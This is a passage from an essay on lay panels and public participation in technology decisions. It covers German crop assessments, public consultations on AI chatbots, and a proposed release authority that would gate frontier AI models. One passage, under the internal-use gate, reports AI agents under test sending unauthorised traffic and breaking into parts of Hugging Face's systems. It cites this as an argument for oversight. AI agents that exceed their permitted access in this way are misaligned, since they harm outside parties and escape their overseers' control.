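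The result is therefore good evidence that a well-run panel achieves little if nobody is waiting for its answer, though it is weak evidence that politicians ignore lay panels. The same mistake has been common, and the Wilson Center report counts at least 16 such US exercises from 1997 to 2010, most with no tie to a government body that could act on their findings.

### Whether lay people judge well

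Experts may also doubt that lay people can deal with a technical subject. In 2006 a panel of 15 Boston residents, including a truck driver and a lawyer, considered biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies. A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported on the same subject that year, so the Wilson Center report could compare the two.

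Both groups saw that test results could harm people if the wrong parties obtained them. The experts often recommended more research or discussion on the ethical questions, while the residents answered those questions and proposed that the law keep the results out of the medical records that employers and insurers receive unless the person tested agreed. The residents also wanted to reduce exposure to chemicals that were building up in people, even if the health effects were still uncertain. Thomas Burke, who chaired the expert committee and also helped steer the lay panel, said the panel had shown that the public could understand the issues.

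This suggests that lay panels could supply some of the moral argument that assessors tend to leave out. But the comparison covers only one subject and does not show that the residents' answers were better. The report's author, Richard Sclove, also advocated lay panels and had helped to organise the first one in the US.

Results are hard to compare across countries because organisers want different things. *Democratising Technology Choices?* (2008), a comparison of four European exercises on agricultural biotechnology, lists aims including making technology more democratic, educating the public, measuring attitudes and countering "extreme" views. An exercise that calmed a public dispute might be a success to a ministry that wanted to introduce a crop, but a failure to people who wanted a real choice about it.

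### How a German assessment lost the question of need

Organisers can settle much of the outcome by choosing the question. From 1991 to 1993 the Social Science Research Center Berlin ran an assessment of herbicide-resistant crops, funded by the federal research ministry. These crops carry an added gene that lets them survive a weedkiller that kills ordinary crops, so a farmer can spray the whole field. The 50 to 60 participants came from industry, environmental groups, government agencies and science. Most were experts or represented an organisation, so they were not a lay panel, but lay panels face the same problem.

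*Transgenic Herbicide-Resistant Crops*, by the organisers van den Daele, Pühler and Sukopp (1997), distinguishes two ways to set up an assessment. A "technology-induced" assessment starts with a new technology and studies its consequences, while a "problem-induced" one starts with a problem, in this case weeds, and compares ways to solve it. The environmental groups wanted the problem-induced kind, which would have examined whether farmers needed the crops at all and how the crops compared with organic farming. The organisers chose the technology-induced kind but added one expert report on weed control in organic farming, and the groups accepted this for the time being.

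This choice shaped the rest of the assessment. Of the 20 expert reports, 13 were mainly about the risks of the plants or the weedkillers. Critics had to show that the crops were dangerous, and their objection failed when they could not. Supporters were expected to show that the crops were useful, but failing to do so had no consequence because the law did not allow a ban for lack of benefit. Van den Daele and colleagues acknowledge that this weakened the debate about need. Participants mostly raised need when arguing about risk, saying that society should not accept an uncertain danger without a good reason.

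The starting point also affected what counted as a benefit. Suppose farmers now use 10 units of weedkiller on a field and the new crops would cut this to 8. The crops reduce spraying by a fifth compared with current practice, but add 8 units compared with an organic field. An assessment that uses current practice as its only baseline will mostly reflect the reduction.

Gill (1993), in *Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung* ("Participatory technology assessment"), gives a further reason to start from the problem. People can simply reject the value judgment that 8,000 road deaths a year are too many, but they would find it much harder to dismiss the claim that public transport would move the same people with far fewer deaths. Comparing alternatives therefore gives people with different values something to argue about. Gill had represented the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic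 engineering that left the assessment early, and so was not a neutral observer.

#### The walkout

The remaining environmental groups withdrew at the start of the final conference in June 1993. They said unpaid work on the assessment took too much of their time and that they could not check all the conference documents, which Gill describes as a pile about 20 centimetres high. They also doubted that the organisers had summarised the discussions fairly, and objected that companies and scientists taking part had applied to plant herbicide-resistant crops outdoors without telling the other participants.

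Van den Daele and colleagues defend the process on each point. They had tried to reduce the imbalance in resources by paying the environmental groups' experts and associated institutes DM 124,000, about 30% of all the expert fees. They argue that fifty people cannot reach conclusions unless somebody drafts them, and that the final conference was designed for raising objections to the drafts. They call the complaint about the field trials serious, but say that no company could afford to join a voluntary assessment if it had to stop work for years. One company had agreed to delay its application until after the final conference, which then took place six months late.

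They also defend the choice of question, arguing that comparing farming systems would have at least doubled the work and that the participants would still have had to examine the crops' risks.

The last point is right about the risks but less convincing about the work. Van den Daele and colleagues themselves say it was sometimes hard to see why the assessment had to settle questions that regulators would test anyway. The organisers could have left more of those questions to the regulators and used the time to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds.

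The walkout does not discredit what the assessment found about risk. The organisers concluded that nobody had shown that genetic engineering, as a method, carried risks that ordinary plant breeding did not. Gill (1996) partly agreed in *Wider die technokratische Engführung der Risikodebatte* ("Against the technocratic narrowing of the risk debate"), but pointed out that particular products could still be dangerous. Soybeans with a Brazil nut gene, for example, could cause fatal allergic reactions. Gill's main complaint was that the assessment had left out how people wanted to eat and farm.

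The same could happen in an AI assessment. If the welfare office asks a panel whether the program is riskier than the present system, the panel may give a careful answer without discussing telephone calls. A panel that could rewrite the question might ask how best to help people fill in their forms.

### Small panels and the wider public

Fifteen people can't represent a country the way a large opinion poll can. If 5% of a city's residents receive welfare, there is a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) that a random panel of 15 residents includes no recipients. If 60% of residents would oppose the welfare program after studying it and 40% would support it, about one random panel in five would still have a majority in favour.

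Real panels are not random samples either, because people have to agree to take part. The organisers of the first US panel telephoned about 1,000 random numbers, found 125 possible participants and chose nine of them. They found the other six through posters and community groups. Guston reports that some organisers thought the selection was biased towards civic-minded people. In *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?* (2011), Scheufele argues more generally that public meetings may not be the best way to involve the public in science policy.

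Supporters can reply that a panel, unlike a poll, shows what a mixed group thinks after studying an issue, and why. People who answer polls have often never studied the issue, and their views can change a lot when they do. In 2008, 74 people in six US states spent a month considering technologies meant to enhance human abilities. The share who expected the benefits to exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%.

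That exercise also suggests checking a small panel's conclusions by running several panels. The six groups wrote separate reports, yet all six worried about whether government regulation would be effective, and five ranked treating disease above research on enhancement. A few unusual panellists are unlikely to have produced that agreement. But all six groups read the same 61-page background document and met online between their own sessions, so they could have shared a bias from the organisers.

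Repeating a panel does not ensure that the people most affected take part. Organisers can reserve places for them or, as Berger did, go to where they live and hear them as witnesses. Doing both would make sense for the welfare program, since one claimant on a panel of 15 could easily be outnumbered.

A panel's conclusion is therefore useful as evidence of which arguments persuade people who have heard both sides, but it is a poor substitute for a vote. No panel should have the final say on a technology merely because its members are ordinary people.

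### Control over the process

Organisers influence a panel even when they try to be fair. They choose the subject, the background reading and the first list of experts, and lay people often stay within the range of options that the experts present. At the first US panel, 6 of the 12 steering committee members were also among the 16 expert speakers. The organisers could not afford to keep all the experts there for cross-examination, which Sclove, in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, called an unfortunate omission.

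The Danish procedure includes several protections. Representatives of opposing interests sit on the steering committee, the panel writes its own questions, and the public can watch the hearing. Panels also sometimes reach conclusions their speakers would not have chosen. Seven of the US panel's 16 speakers came from companies, yet the panel wanted telecommunications firms to give up part of their profits to widen access to technology.

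These protections work only if the panel can question the task itself. If a government asks how to introduce a technology safely, even a balanced set of experts will advise on how to introduce it, not whether to. The invitation to a panel on deployment should therefore state that "no" is a possible answer, and at least one witness should present the best alternative to the technology.

Organisers should also disclose what they want. Gill reports that van den Daele told the final German conference that he hoped to turn the environmental groups away from "senseless resistance" to genetic engineering. A chair can hold such a view and still be fair, but participants should know it before they join. The same applies to developers. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (Verma, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) found that public discussions about fusion power seldom ask developers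 to state their own values.

### Dissent within a consensus

Seeking consensus can hide disagreement. Suppose nine members of a panel would allow the welfare program with a human check and six would reject it altogether. All fifteen might sign a statement that the city should proceed only with great care, but the city council would not learn from it that six members wanted to stop.

The Danish Board sought agreement because a legislature has to pass one policy, however divided it is, and it helps to know whether a mixed group of citizens can settle on one. Looking for common ground also makes panellists answer each other's arguments. But the Board did not insist on full agreement, and Danish reports often listed the points still in dispute. In the Netherlands, a 1993 conference on animal biotechnology published separate majority and minority opinions, and the Dutch organisers renamed the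 procedure a "public debate".

A right to a minority report gives members less reason to listen if they know from the start that they can publish whatever they like. For this reason, Van den Daele and colleagues ruled out dissents that nobody could answer. When the environmental groups asked for about a fifth of the final report and DM 50,000 to write a dissent, the organisers said the money had run out. According to Gill, the organisers eventually offered space for a minority opinion, but the talks failed over the groups' request for more resources.

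A panel can avoid most of this problem by discussing the subject first and recording dissent at the end. For a deployment decision, it could publish how many members chose each verdict, along with each side's reasons and any replies. Organisers would need to set aside time and money for this before they know who will dissent.

### Advice that authorities ignore

Authorities can ignore a lay panel as easily as a report from a parliamentary office. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council asked the city to stop its welfare algorithm, but the city went ahead with a pilot. If this happens often, people may reasonably conclude that panels are a way to make a decision look democratic after it has been made.

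Making a panel's verdict binding would be a poor solution, because panellists have no more mandate from voters than assessors do. A more modest option is a duty to respond, under which the authority can reject the advice but must explain why. Some British local authorities have accepted such a duty by contract when they commissioned a citizens' jury, a similar panel. The Wilson Center report also suggests that authorities should not make the relevant decision just before the panel reports.

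Gill raises a serious objection to tying panels closely to decisions. If participants know that a decision depends on them, they may bargain for their own side instead of considering new ideas. This is a bigger danger for stakeholders, who answer to organisations, than for lay people who have no stake in the product. A duty to respond also puts less pressure on a panel than a binding vote.

An authority could still meet the duty with a paragraph of polite generalities. The duty would be stronger if the authority had to answer each recommendation, say what evidence would change its mind, and publish its answer before acting. Amsterdam would then have had to explain publicly, before the pilot, why it preferred an algorithm to the Participation Council's alternatives. The city might still have gone ahead, but the elected city council would have had the explanation in time to challenge it.

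## What the public has been asked about AI

A lay panel can help with a deployment decision only if someone asks it about deployment. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have asked well over 100,000 people about AI. They have mostly asked how a chatbot should behave or how governments should regulate AI, and have seldom asked whether anyone should release a system at all.

### How a chatbot should behave

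Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that the model learns to follow when choosing between possible answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried replacing the company's list with one written by the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

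1. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
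4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions.
5. The researchers scored each statement by how widely both groups accepted it, and kept the best until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list.
6. They trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same.

The score in the fifth step multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

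score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The cut-off was 0.723. If group A is twice as large as group B, a statement that 95% of A and 70% of B accept has about 87% support overall but scores only 0.67, so it fails. A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74 and passes. The formula therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one.

The two lists shared about half of their concepts. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write workable rules, but weaker evidence that the rules worked better because the public wrote them, since experts could also have stressed impartiality.

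In the instructions, the researchers told participants that their statements would become rules for training a chatbot, so the decision to build it had already been made. The researchers also removed statements that couldn't be put into practice through such rules, for example that the AI should report illegal activity. They would probably also have removed a statement that nobody should build the chatbot, because it can't be turned into an instruction for choosing between two answers.

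The scoring formula would also work poorly for release decisions. If 60% of each group wanted to withhold a model and 40% wanted to release it, "withhold" would score 0.36 and "release" 0.16. Neither option would pass, and the company would presumably follow its existing plan.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model told to apply the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

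People agreed with the AI model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the rules match people's views, because the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The researchers did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

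Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab run forums that use deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups and answer again. Their 2023 forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide chatbots, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Another, in October 2024, covered how AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should interact with people (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025).

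Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that in November 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies asked 503 people in India and the United States how companies and users should use AI agents and where agents were most valuable. The lab publishes the results after each forum. Meta says it discusses them with its teams, which leaves it free to decide what to do with them.

### How governments should regulate AI

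Governments more often invite written comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compare three such invitations:

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Models with downloadable weights | Plan for ethical and sustainable adoption of AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
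| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% |
| What followed | An interim response that linked concerns to planned measures | A report that did not show how comments had shaped it | A final plan, six days later, with the draft's structure and content |

None of the governments publicised its invitation widely. The US notice contained nine main questions and 52 further ones, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft plan two days before comments opened and did not attach it to the invitation. Australia made more effort, holding roundtables and an online meeting for 345 people. A public inquiry's report on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, came out during Australia's consultation and may have made people more willing to comment.

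Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed and consulted the public and acknowledged its comments, but that none was "responsive", because none really changed policy. This seems fair for Colombia, which could hardly have reconsidered its plan in six days, but harsh for Australia, which set up a temporary expert group after people asked for specialised oversight. A government can also listen to a comment and reject it for a good reason, so whether it changed policy is an imperfect test of whether it listened.

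The way people came to take part is a bigger problem than the low numbers. A small lay panel can be useful if its organiser chooses a mixed group, but when several hundred people volunteer, most may have a stake in the answer, as happened in the United States.

Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling company YouGov conducted in November and December 2025. Of those surveyed, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. AI companies currently make most release decisions, but only 15% of respondents trusted them to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

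Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask 80,508 people what they wanted from AI, whether they had got it and what scared them, as reported in The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. The interviewees used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, so the survey probably missed people who object to AI strongly enough to avoid it.

### Whether to deploy a system

The American request for comments came close to a release question, since it concerned models that anyone can download. The answers could have influenced policy on how developers release such models. But the agency was gathering material for a report to the White House, and commenters could not block a particular model.

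Another Meta forum in November 2025 dealt with AI glasses and other wearable devices. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that participants considered who should decide on the use of AI glasses in different environments. This is a question about deployment in particular places. For example, a school that bans the glasses decides against deployment in its classrooms, even though the glasses stay on sale.

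*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 projects in which the public or affected groups took part in shaping AI. People helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, evaluation in 57 and deployment in only 33, with some projects counted at more than one stage. Taking part in deployment does not necessarily include a right to refuse it.

Mushkani's map is incomplete, partly because he searched mainly in English and German. North America and Europe account for half of the projects. He also included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so the map probably makes public influence look more common than it is.

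None of the public exercises run by Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta could have stopped a release. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used the public's constitution for a research model and later used one of its clauses to train a model it released. OpenAI's participants judged possible answers, and Meta treated its forums as advisory.

In other fields, affected people sometimes have the power to refuse a project. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2013 Indian law on compulsory land purchases. If the government wants to acquire land for a private company to use for a public purpose, 80% of the affected families must consent, so the purchase is stopped if more than 20% refuse.

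The rule works because officials can list the families and there is a specific purchase to refuse. A city could list the welfare claimants a screening program would affect, but nobody can list everyone a frontier model would affect. Another drawback of a high threshold is that a fifth of the families can block a project that would benefit many other people.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues propose six "Democracy Levels", which grade how much power an authority, such as a company or government, has handed to a democratic process. They place Meta's forums and, with some hesitation, Anthropic's constitution experiment at level 1. By the same definitions, OpenAI's exercise and the three government consultations also belong at level 1.

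| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 | Gives advice when the authority asks for it | Anthropic's experiment, OpenAI's exercise, Meta's forums and the government consultations |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance | A public panel's release decision that the company could still veto |
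| 3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible | The same panel without the veto |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a condition set in advance is met | A binding panel before every frontier release |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | A permanent public body with control over the release rules |

The examples at levels 2 to 5 are hypothetical, but Ovadya and colleagues also place one real body, Meta's Oversight Board, at level 4. The board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The levels measure how much power has moved. Ovadya and colleagues assess separately whether a process is representative, well informed and trusted, and they warn that binding a company to a poor process could lead to bad decisions.

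Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, one of the companies it grades, though Meta's level 1 grade does not suggest favouritism. A more important limitation is that the levels measure how much power a panel has over a question, however narrow the question is. A panel with binding power over a chatbot's tone would reach level 3, while a panel that could only advise against releasing the chatbot would stay at level 1, despite being much closer to the deployment decision. Anyone using the levels should therefore record the question as well as the grade.

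Ovadya and colleagues do not say which level is right for which decision, but they see a stronger case for sharing power when a decision affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the burden. Their examples of decisions that may qualify include which safety standards a model must meet before release.

Experts like the idea of more public participation but are less sure that it will happen. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European specialists in AI policy over two rounds in 2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey method meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated new ways for the public to take part in EU AI governance, such as citizen panels, at 4.14 for desirability and 2.82 for probability.

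A score of 2.82 is just below the neutral midpoint, so the experts were only mildly doubtful that it would happen. They also ranked citizen participation last among five priorities for AI governance, but only narrowly, with an average rank of 3.14 against 2.81 for the top priority. The panel was small and included only three people from industry. One expert thought it was even more important to define the mechanisms that public participation would feed into. The weak results of the government consultations support that view.

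### How to measure "strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would give the public far more power than any of these exercises. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

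Under the second condition, development does not go ahead if the public is undecided, whereas a company that consults the public today can release its model whatever people say. But the statement does not specify how to measure buy-in, and the result could depend heavily on the method.

#### What to ask, and whom

One difficulty is that results can depend on how the question is asked. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of Americans put slowing AI development for safety among their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity. Some of the other 73% may also have supported slowing it but preferred three other measures, so a yes-or-no question might have found a majority in favour. A government could therefore choose the format that gave the answer it wanted, unless it had to publish in advance both the question and the level of support required.

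Who is asked matters just as much. If 60% of the roughly 340 million people in the United States approved of superintelligence but only 30% of the other 7.9 billion people in the world did, global approval would be about 31%. Superintelligence would affect people everywhere, so a vote in the developer's country would leave out most of those at risk. A worldwide vote would be very hard to organise, especially in countries where people can't speak freely.

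Widespread use of AI is a poor substitute for asking people what they want, because they can find a product useful and still not trust its maker to decide what to build next. People who used AI every day both at work and at home were less likely than others to want AI development slowed or stopped, but 74% of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of the whole sample.

#### When polls and deliberation disagree

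Polls and deliberation can produce different answers because people learn something while deliberating, as probably happened in the American exercise on human enhancement. The answers can also differ because the organisers' material favours one side, or because people willing to spend a weekend discussing AI are unlike those who will only answer a survey.

A control group, which answers the same surveys without deliberating, helps to separate these effects. Suppose support for superintelligence rises from 40% to 55% among participants, and from 40% to 50% in a similar control group. News during that period probably explains ten points of the rise, and deliberation the other five. The Stanford lab used a control group in the forum on wearable devices. But a control group can't show whether the five points came from good arguments or slanted material. People, preferably from both sides, have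 to check the material to find that out.

Strong buy-in would need support from both methods, and neither result should automatically override the other if they disagree. When a poll favours lifting the prohibition but people who have studied the subject oppose it, the public's approval may rest on a misunderstanding. When informed participants favour lifting it but the poll does not, the government has a reason to publish their arguments and ask the public again, but not to proceed, because a few hundred participants can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

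### The charge of participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes a decision look legitimate without giving the people consulted any power over it. Mushkani describes a related criticism, that participation becomes "validation theater" when communities supply data or legitimacy but have no meaningful influence.

The charge is most serious when an organiser uses the answer to one question as if it settled another. Suppose 1,000 people help a company decide how politely its chatbot should refuse requests. When critics later object to the chatbot's release, the company truthfully replies that it designed the chatbot with the public, but nobody asked those people about the release. Amsterdam's research platform came close to this when it credited the welfare recipients' council with valuable input on an algorithm that the council had asked the city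 to drop.

Even an honest organiser can narrow the debate. Jane Suiter, a political scientist who helped to design Ireland's citizens' assembly, told Democracy Technologies, a news site, that she worried about who was setting the agenda in online deliberations on AI. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, similarly argues that the more thorough a document like Anthropic's constitution for Claude is, the more it seems to settle questions that should stay open for public debate. A constitution written with the public's help could have the same effect, and might be harder to criticise.

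Defenders reply that limited consultation still improves decisions. If a company is going to release a chatbot anyway, they say, its users are better off when someone has asked the public about its rules. Jauhar and colleagues argue that participation makes the process fairer and gives developers information they would otherwise lack. The constitution experiment offers some support, since the public's list stressed accessibility more than Anthropic's did. Organisations may also need practice before they can share more power, and Ovadya and colleagues warn that taking on too much at once can backfire.

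This is a good defence of asking the public about a chatbot's behaviour, but a Meta representative took it too far in telling Democracy Technologies that more diverse and democratic input "can only be a good thing". Such input can be a bad thing if it persuades legislators that the public has already approved a product. An organiser can reduce that risk by stating which decisions were not open to discussion and which proposals it rejected, and by not citing the exercise as consent to anything else.

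OpenAI's exercise meets this standard fairly well. The company published its data and admitted that it had set some proposals aside and that a largely automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. It also presented the exercise as about its models' behaviour, not as approval for releasing them.

The argument that companies need practice weakens with time. Meta has held community forums since at least 2022, so it could now ask a forum whether to launch a product while it is still willing to cancel the launch. It could also publish its reasons if it rejects the forum's answer.

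## Designing a go/no-go step for frontier model releases

### A balloon at a stage gate

In 2011 British scientists planned to pump a small amount of water through a hose to a balloon tethered one kilometre up. The test was part of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a study of whether particles sprayed high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The water was very unlikely to hurt anyone, but the test was a step towards equipment that might change the global climate. The public research council funding the project therefore added a stage gate, a fixed point at which a project may continue only if it meets stated criteria.

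Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, describe the gate. The team had to satisfy an independent panel that:

- it had identified and managed the risks, and they were acceptable;
- the test complied with the relevant regulations;
- it would communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
- it had described the possible applications and impacts and had arranged to keep reviewing them;
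- it had found ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel decided that the team had met the criteria on risk and regulation but needed to do more on the other three. This was a "not yet", and the research council postponed the flight. The team cancelled it in May 2012 without returning to the panel for a final decision. Some people involved had applied for a patent on related technology, which created a possible conflict of interest. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, also cited the lack of rules for geoengineering experiments.

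The gate made a physically harmless test wait for social reasons, which none of the frontier developers' policies would do. But no criterion covered who would own the technology, even though ownership was one reason the test ended. And the team only had to find ways of learning the public's views, so it could in principle have passed with most of the public opposed. Stilgoe and his co-authors developed their ideas partly by working with the project, so they are not neutral judges of the gate. A single university experiment is also weak evidence of how well a gate would work on a company that expected to earn billions from passing it.

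### Four gates for a frontier model

Frontier developers already have release procedures, and outsiders grade them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for its go/no-go protocol, although the developer's own executives make the final decision. A gate that could stop an unwilling developer would need a law. Suppose a country creates a release authority, independent of ministers and developers, and requires its approval for models past a capability threshold. The authority could check a model at four points:

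| Gate | When it falls | What evaluators supply | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Before a training run above a set amount of computing power | Forecasts based on smaller models, and a check of the developer's security | The authority, if it wants to stop the run |
| Internal use | Before the model acts as an agent on the developer's own systems | Tests of isolation, monitoring and shutdown | The developer |
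| Release | Before outsiders can use the model | Tests of abilities, behaviour and safeguards, and a comparison with existing models | The developer |
| Weights | Before anyone can download the model | The same tests with the safeguards removed, and an estimate of how soon others will have a similar model | The developer |

The training gate should be the easiest to pass. It comes at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when nobody knows much about the model's effects, so demanding proof of benefit would stop useful research.

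The internal-use gate exists because a model can do harm before its release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents under test, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and a single gate at release would have come too late to prevent it.

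#### Evidence, purpose and alternatives

The evaluators would work for the authority. For each test they would report the result, its margin of error, the pass mark and the date the authority set it. They would also list what they had not tested.

The developer would state the model's purpose. Nobody can judge the need for thousands of uses at once, so the developer would explain what the model adds to existing models and why a more restricted release would not serve the same purpose. The developer would also disclose patents and other financial interests, which the SPICE criteria left out.

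Someone other than the developer should present the alternatives, because the developer has little reason to look hard for them. A parliamentary technology assessment office could do this, with a paid opponent to argue against release. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a precedent from the Catholic Church, which for about four centuries had an official argue against every candidate for sainthood. The Church stripped that role of its power in 1983 and then created saints much faster. This is weak evidence that the official had been holding back approvals, since the pope who made the change may have wanted more saints. A better reason to pay an opponent is that unpaid critics run out of time, as the environmental groups in the German crop assessment said they had.

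#### The lay panel

Once a year, a standing panel of 16 people would propose safety bars and say which kinds of benefit could justify the remaining risk. Its members would be drawn by lottery to reflect the population and replaced a few at a time. The legislature would adopt or amend the panel's proposals. At present each developer sets its own bars, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats making them comparable as an unsolved problem.

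The panel would also review any release that raises a question the adopted criteria don't settle, such as the first model able to break into well-protected systems unaided. Each member would choose one of the four verdicts. If a majority chose "not yet" or "no", the release would wait for up to 60 days while the authority responded publicly to the panel's reasons. The authority would then decide.

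Because the panel has no mandate from voters, it could delay a model but not veto it. Only the authority could refuse a release, and the developer could appeal to a court. Ministers could not order a release or a refusal, though the legislature could change the criteria for later cases. Groups facing a particular danger could ask the panel to hear a case.

#### What the authority publishes, and what reopens a refusal

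Before a release, the authority would publish the stated purpose, the alternatives, a summary of the test results, the panel's vote with both sides' reasons, any conditions, and the name of the official who decided. If it withheld anything, it would say so, give the reason, and set a date for reconsidering.

A refusal would apply to one model and one type of release. It would reopen if:

- the developer proposed a narrower release;
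- a new safeguard dealt with the reason for the refusal;
- an alternative that the authority had relied on failed, or the need grew;
- similar models became so widely available that the refusal no longer protected anyone.

The authority would not reopen a refusal because the model scored better on tests that had played no part in that decision. It would also review every refusal after a year, so that none lasted merely because everyone had forgotten it. It would reopen an approval after a serious incident, or if the developer wanted to give the model more users, tools or independence.

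### Three recent proposals

Several parts of this procedure exist in more detail elsewhere, in proposals for smaller or more local decisions.

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, sets out a method for companies deciding which AI projects to try and which to expand. It applies its rules to an expansion in a fixed order:

1. If something prohibits the proposal, the company stops it.
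2. If the proposal contradicts itself or triggers a veto, the company redesigns it.
3. If information is missing, the company defers the decision.
4. If the evidence of value is contradictory, the pilot continues.
5. If the project fails the value check, the company redesigns or stops it.
6. If it fails the risk check, the company redesigns it.
7. If it passes both, it expands. In any other case the pilot continues.

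Risk and value are separate checks, so a project that fails on risk cannot go ahead, whatever its projected benefit. A release authority should adopt this rule, along with the rule that evidence counts only for the scale and independence at which it was gathered. Srivastava illustrates the second rule with an invented program that pays refunds. At 300 cases a day, unsafe payments would cost about $219,000 a year even if none were caught, which is within the company's $300,000 limit. At 1,644 cases a day, they would cost $1.2 million, so the company would have to catch 75% of them, but its reviewers would catch only 31%, a shortfall that a successful pilot would not have revealed.

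Srivastava also calculates how much testing a claim about a safeguard needs. A safeguard that catches only 95% of dangerous requests has just under a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If evaluators plant 59 dangerous requests and the safeguard catches them all, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such requests, though only for the kinds they planted.

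The method has not been field-tested, and its thresholds are provisional. It suits decisions about refunds better than decisions about releasing frontier models, since a company knows roughly what a wrong refund costs. The method always sends a project that fails only on risk back for redesign, which amounts to "not yet", but an authority deciding whether to allow downloadable weights also needs the option of a plain "no".

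*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) is more useful on how to record a disagreement. It proposes a process for policymakers who must decide how to respond to an AI system, with three stages that Fourie calls spaces. Policymakers first settle the scope, the participants and the decision rule, including what happens if nobody agrees. A wider group then discusses how the system would affect people's capabilities and opportunities in areas such as health, education and work. This group includes experts who don't work for the developer and affected people who answer an open invitation. Finally, the policymakers apply the decision rule, record the dissenting views and publish a report with their reasons.

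Fixing the decision rule beforehand matters because officials who choose it afterwards can pick the one that gives the answer they want. If nine panellists favour release and seven oppose it, the model passes under a majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. Fourie's discussion also starts from benefit, which most AI rules neglect. But developers' representatives take part in both the opening and closing stages, so a release authority would have to ensure that they gave evidence but did not help decide. An open invitation would also attract organised groups more easily than people who don't know that a system affects them.

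*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes standing panels, called deliberative cells, for cities that use AI to assess or plan public spaces. A cell has 12 to 18 members, most of them chosen to reflect the city's diversity. The city pays members and provides childcare and translation. The cell meets every quarter, and also after a cluster of complaints or a change in how a system behaves. It can recommend that the city suspend, revise or retire a system. A council committee authorises the most consequential uses, and an independent office hears appeals.

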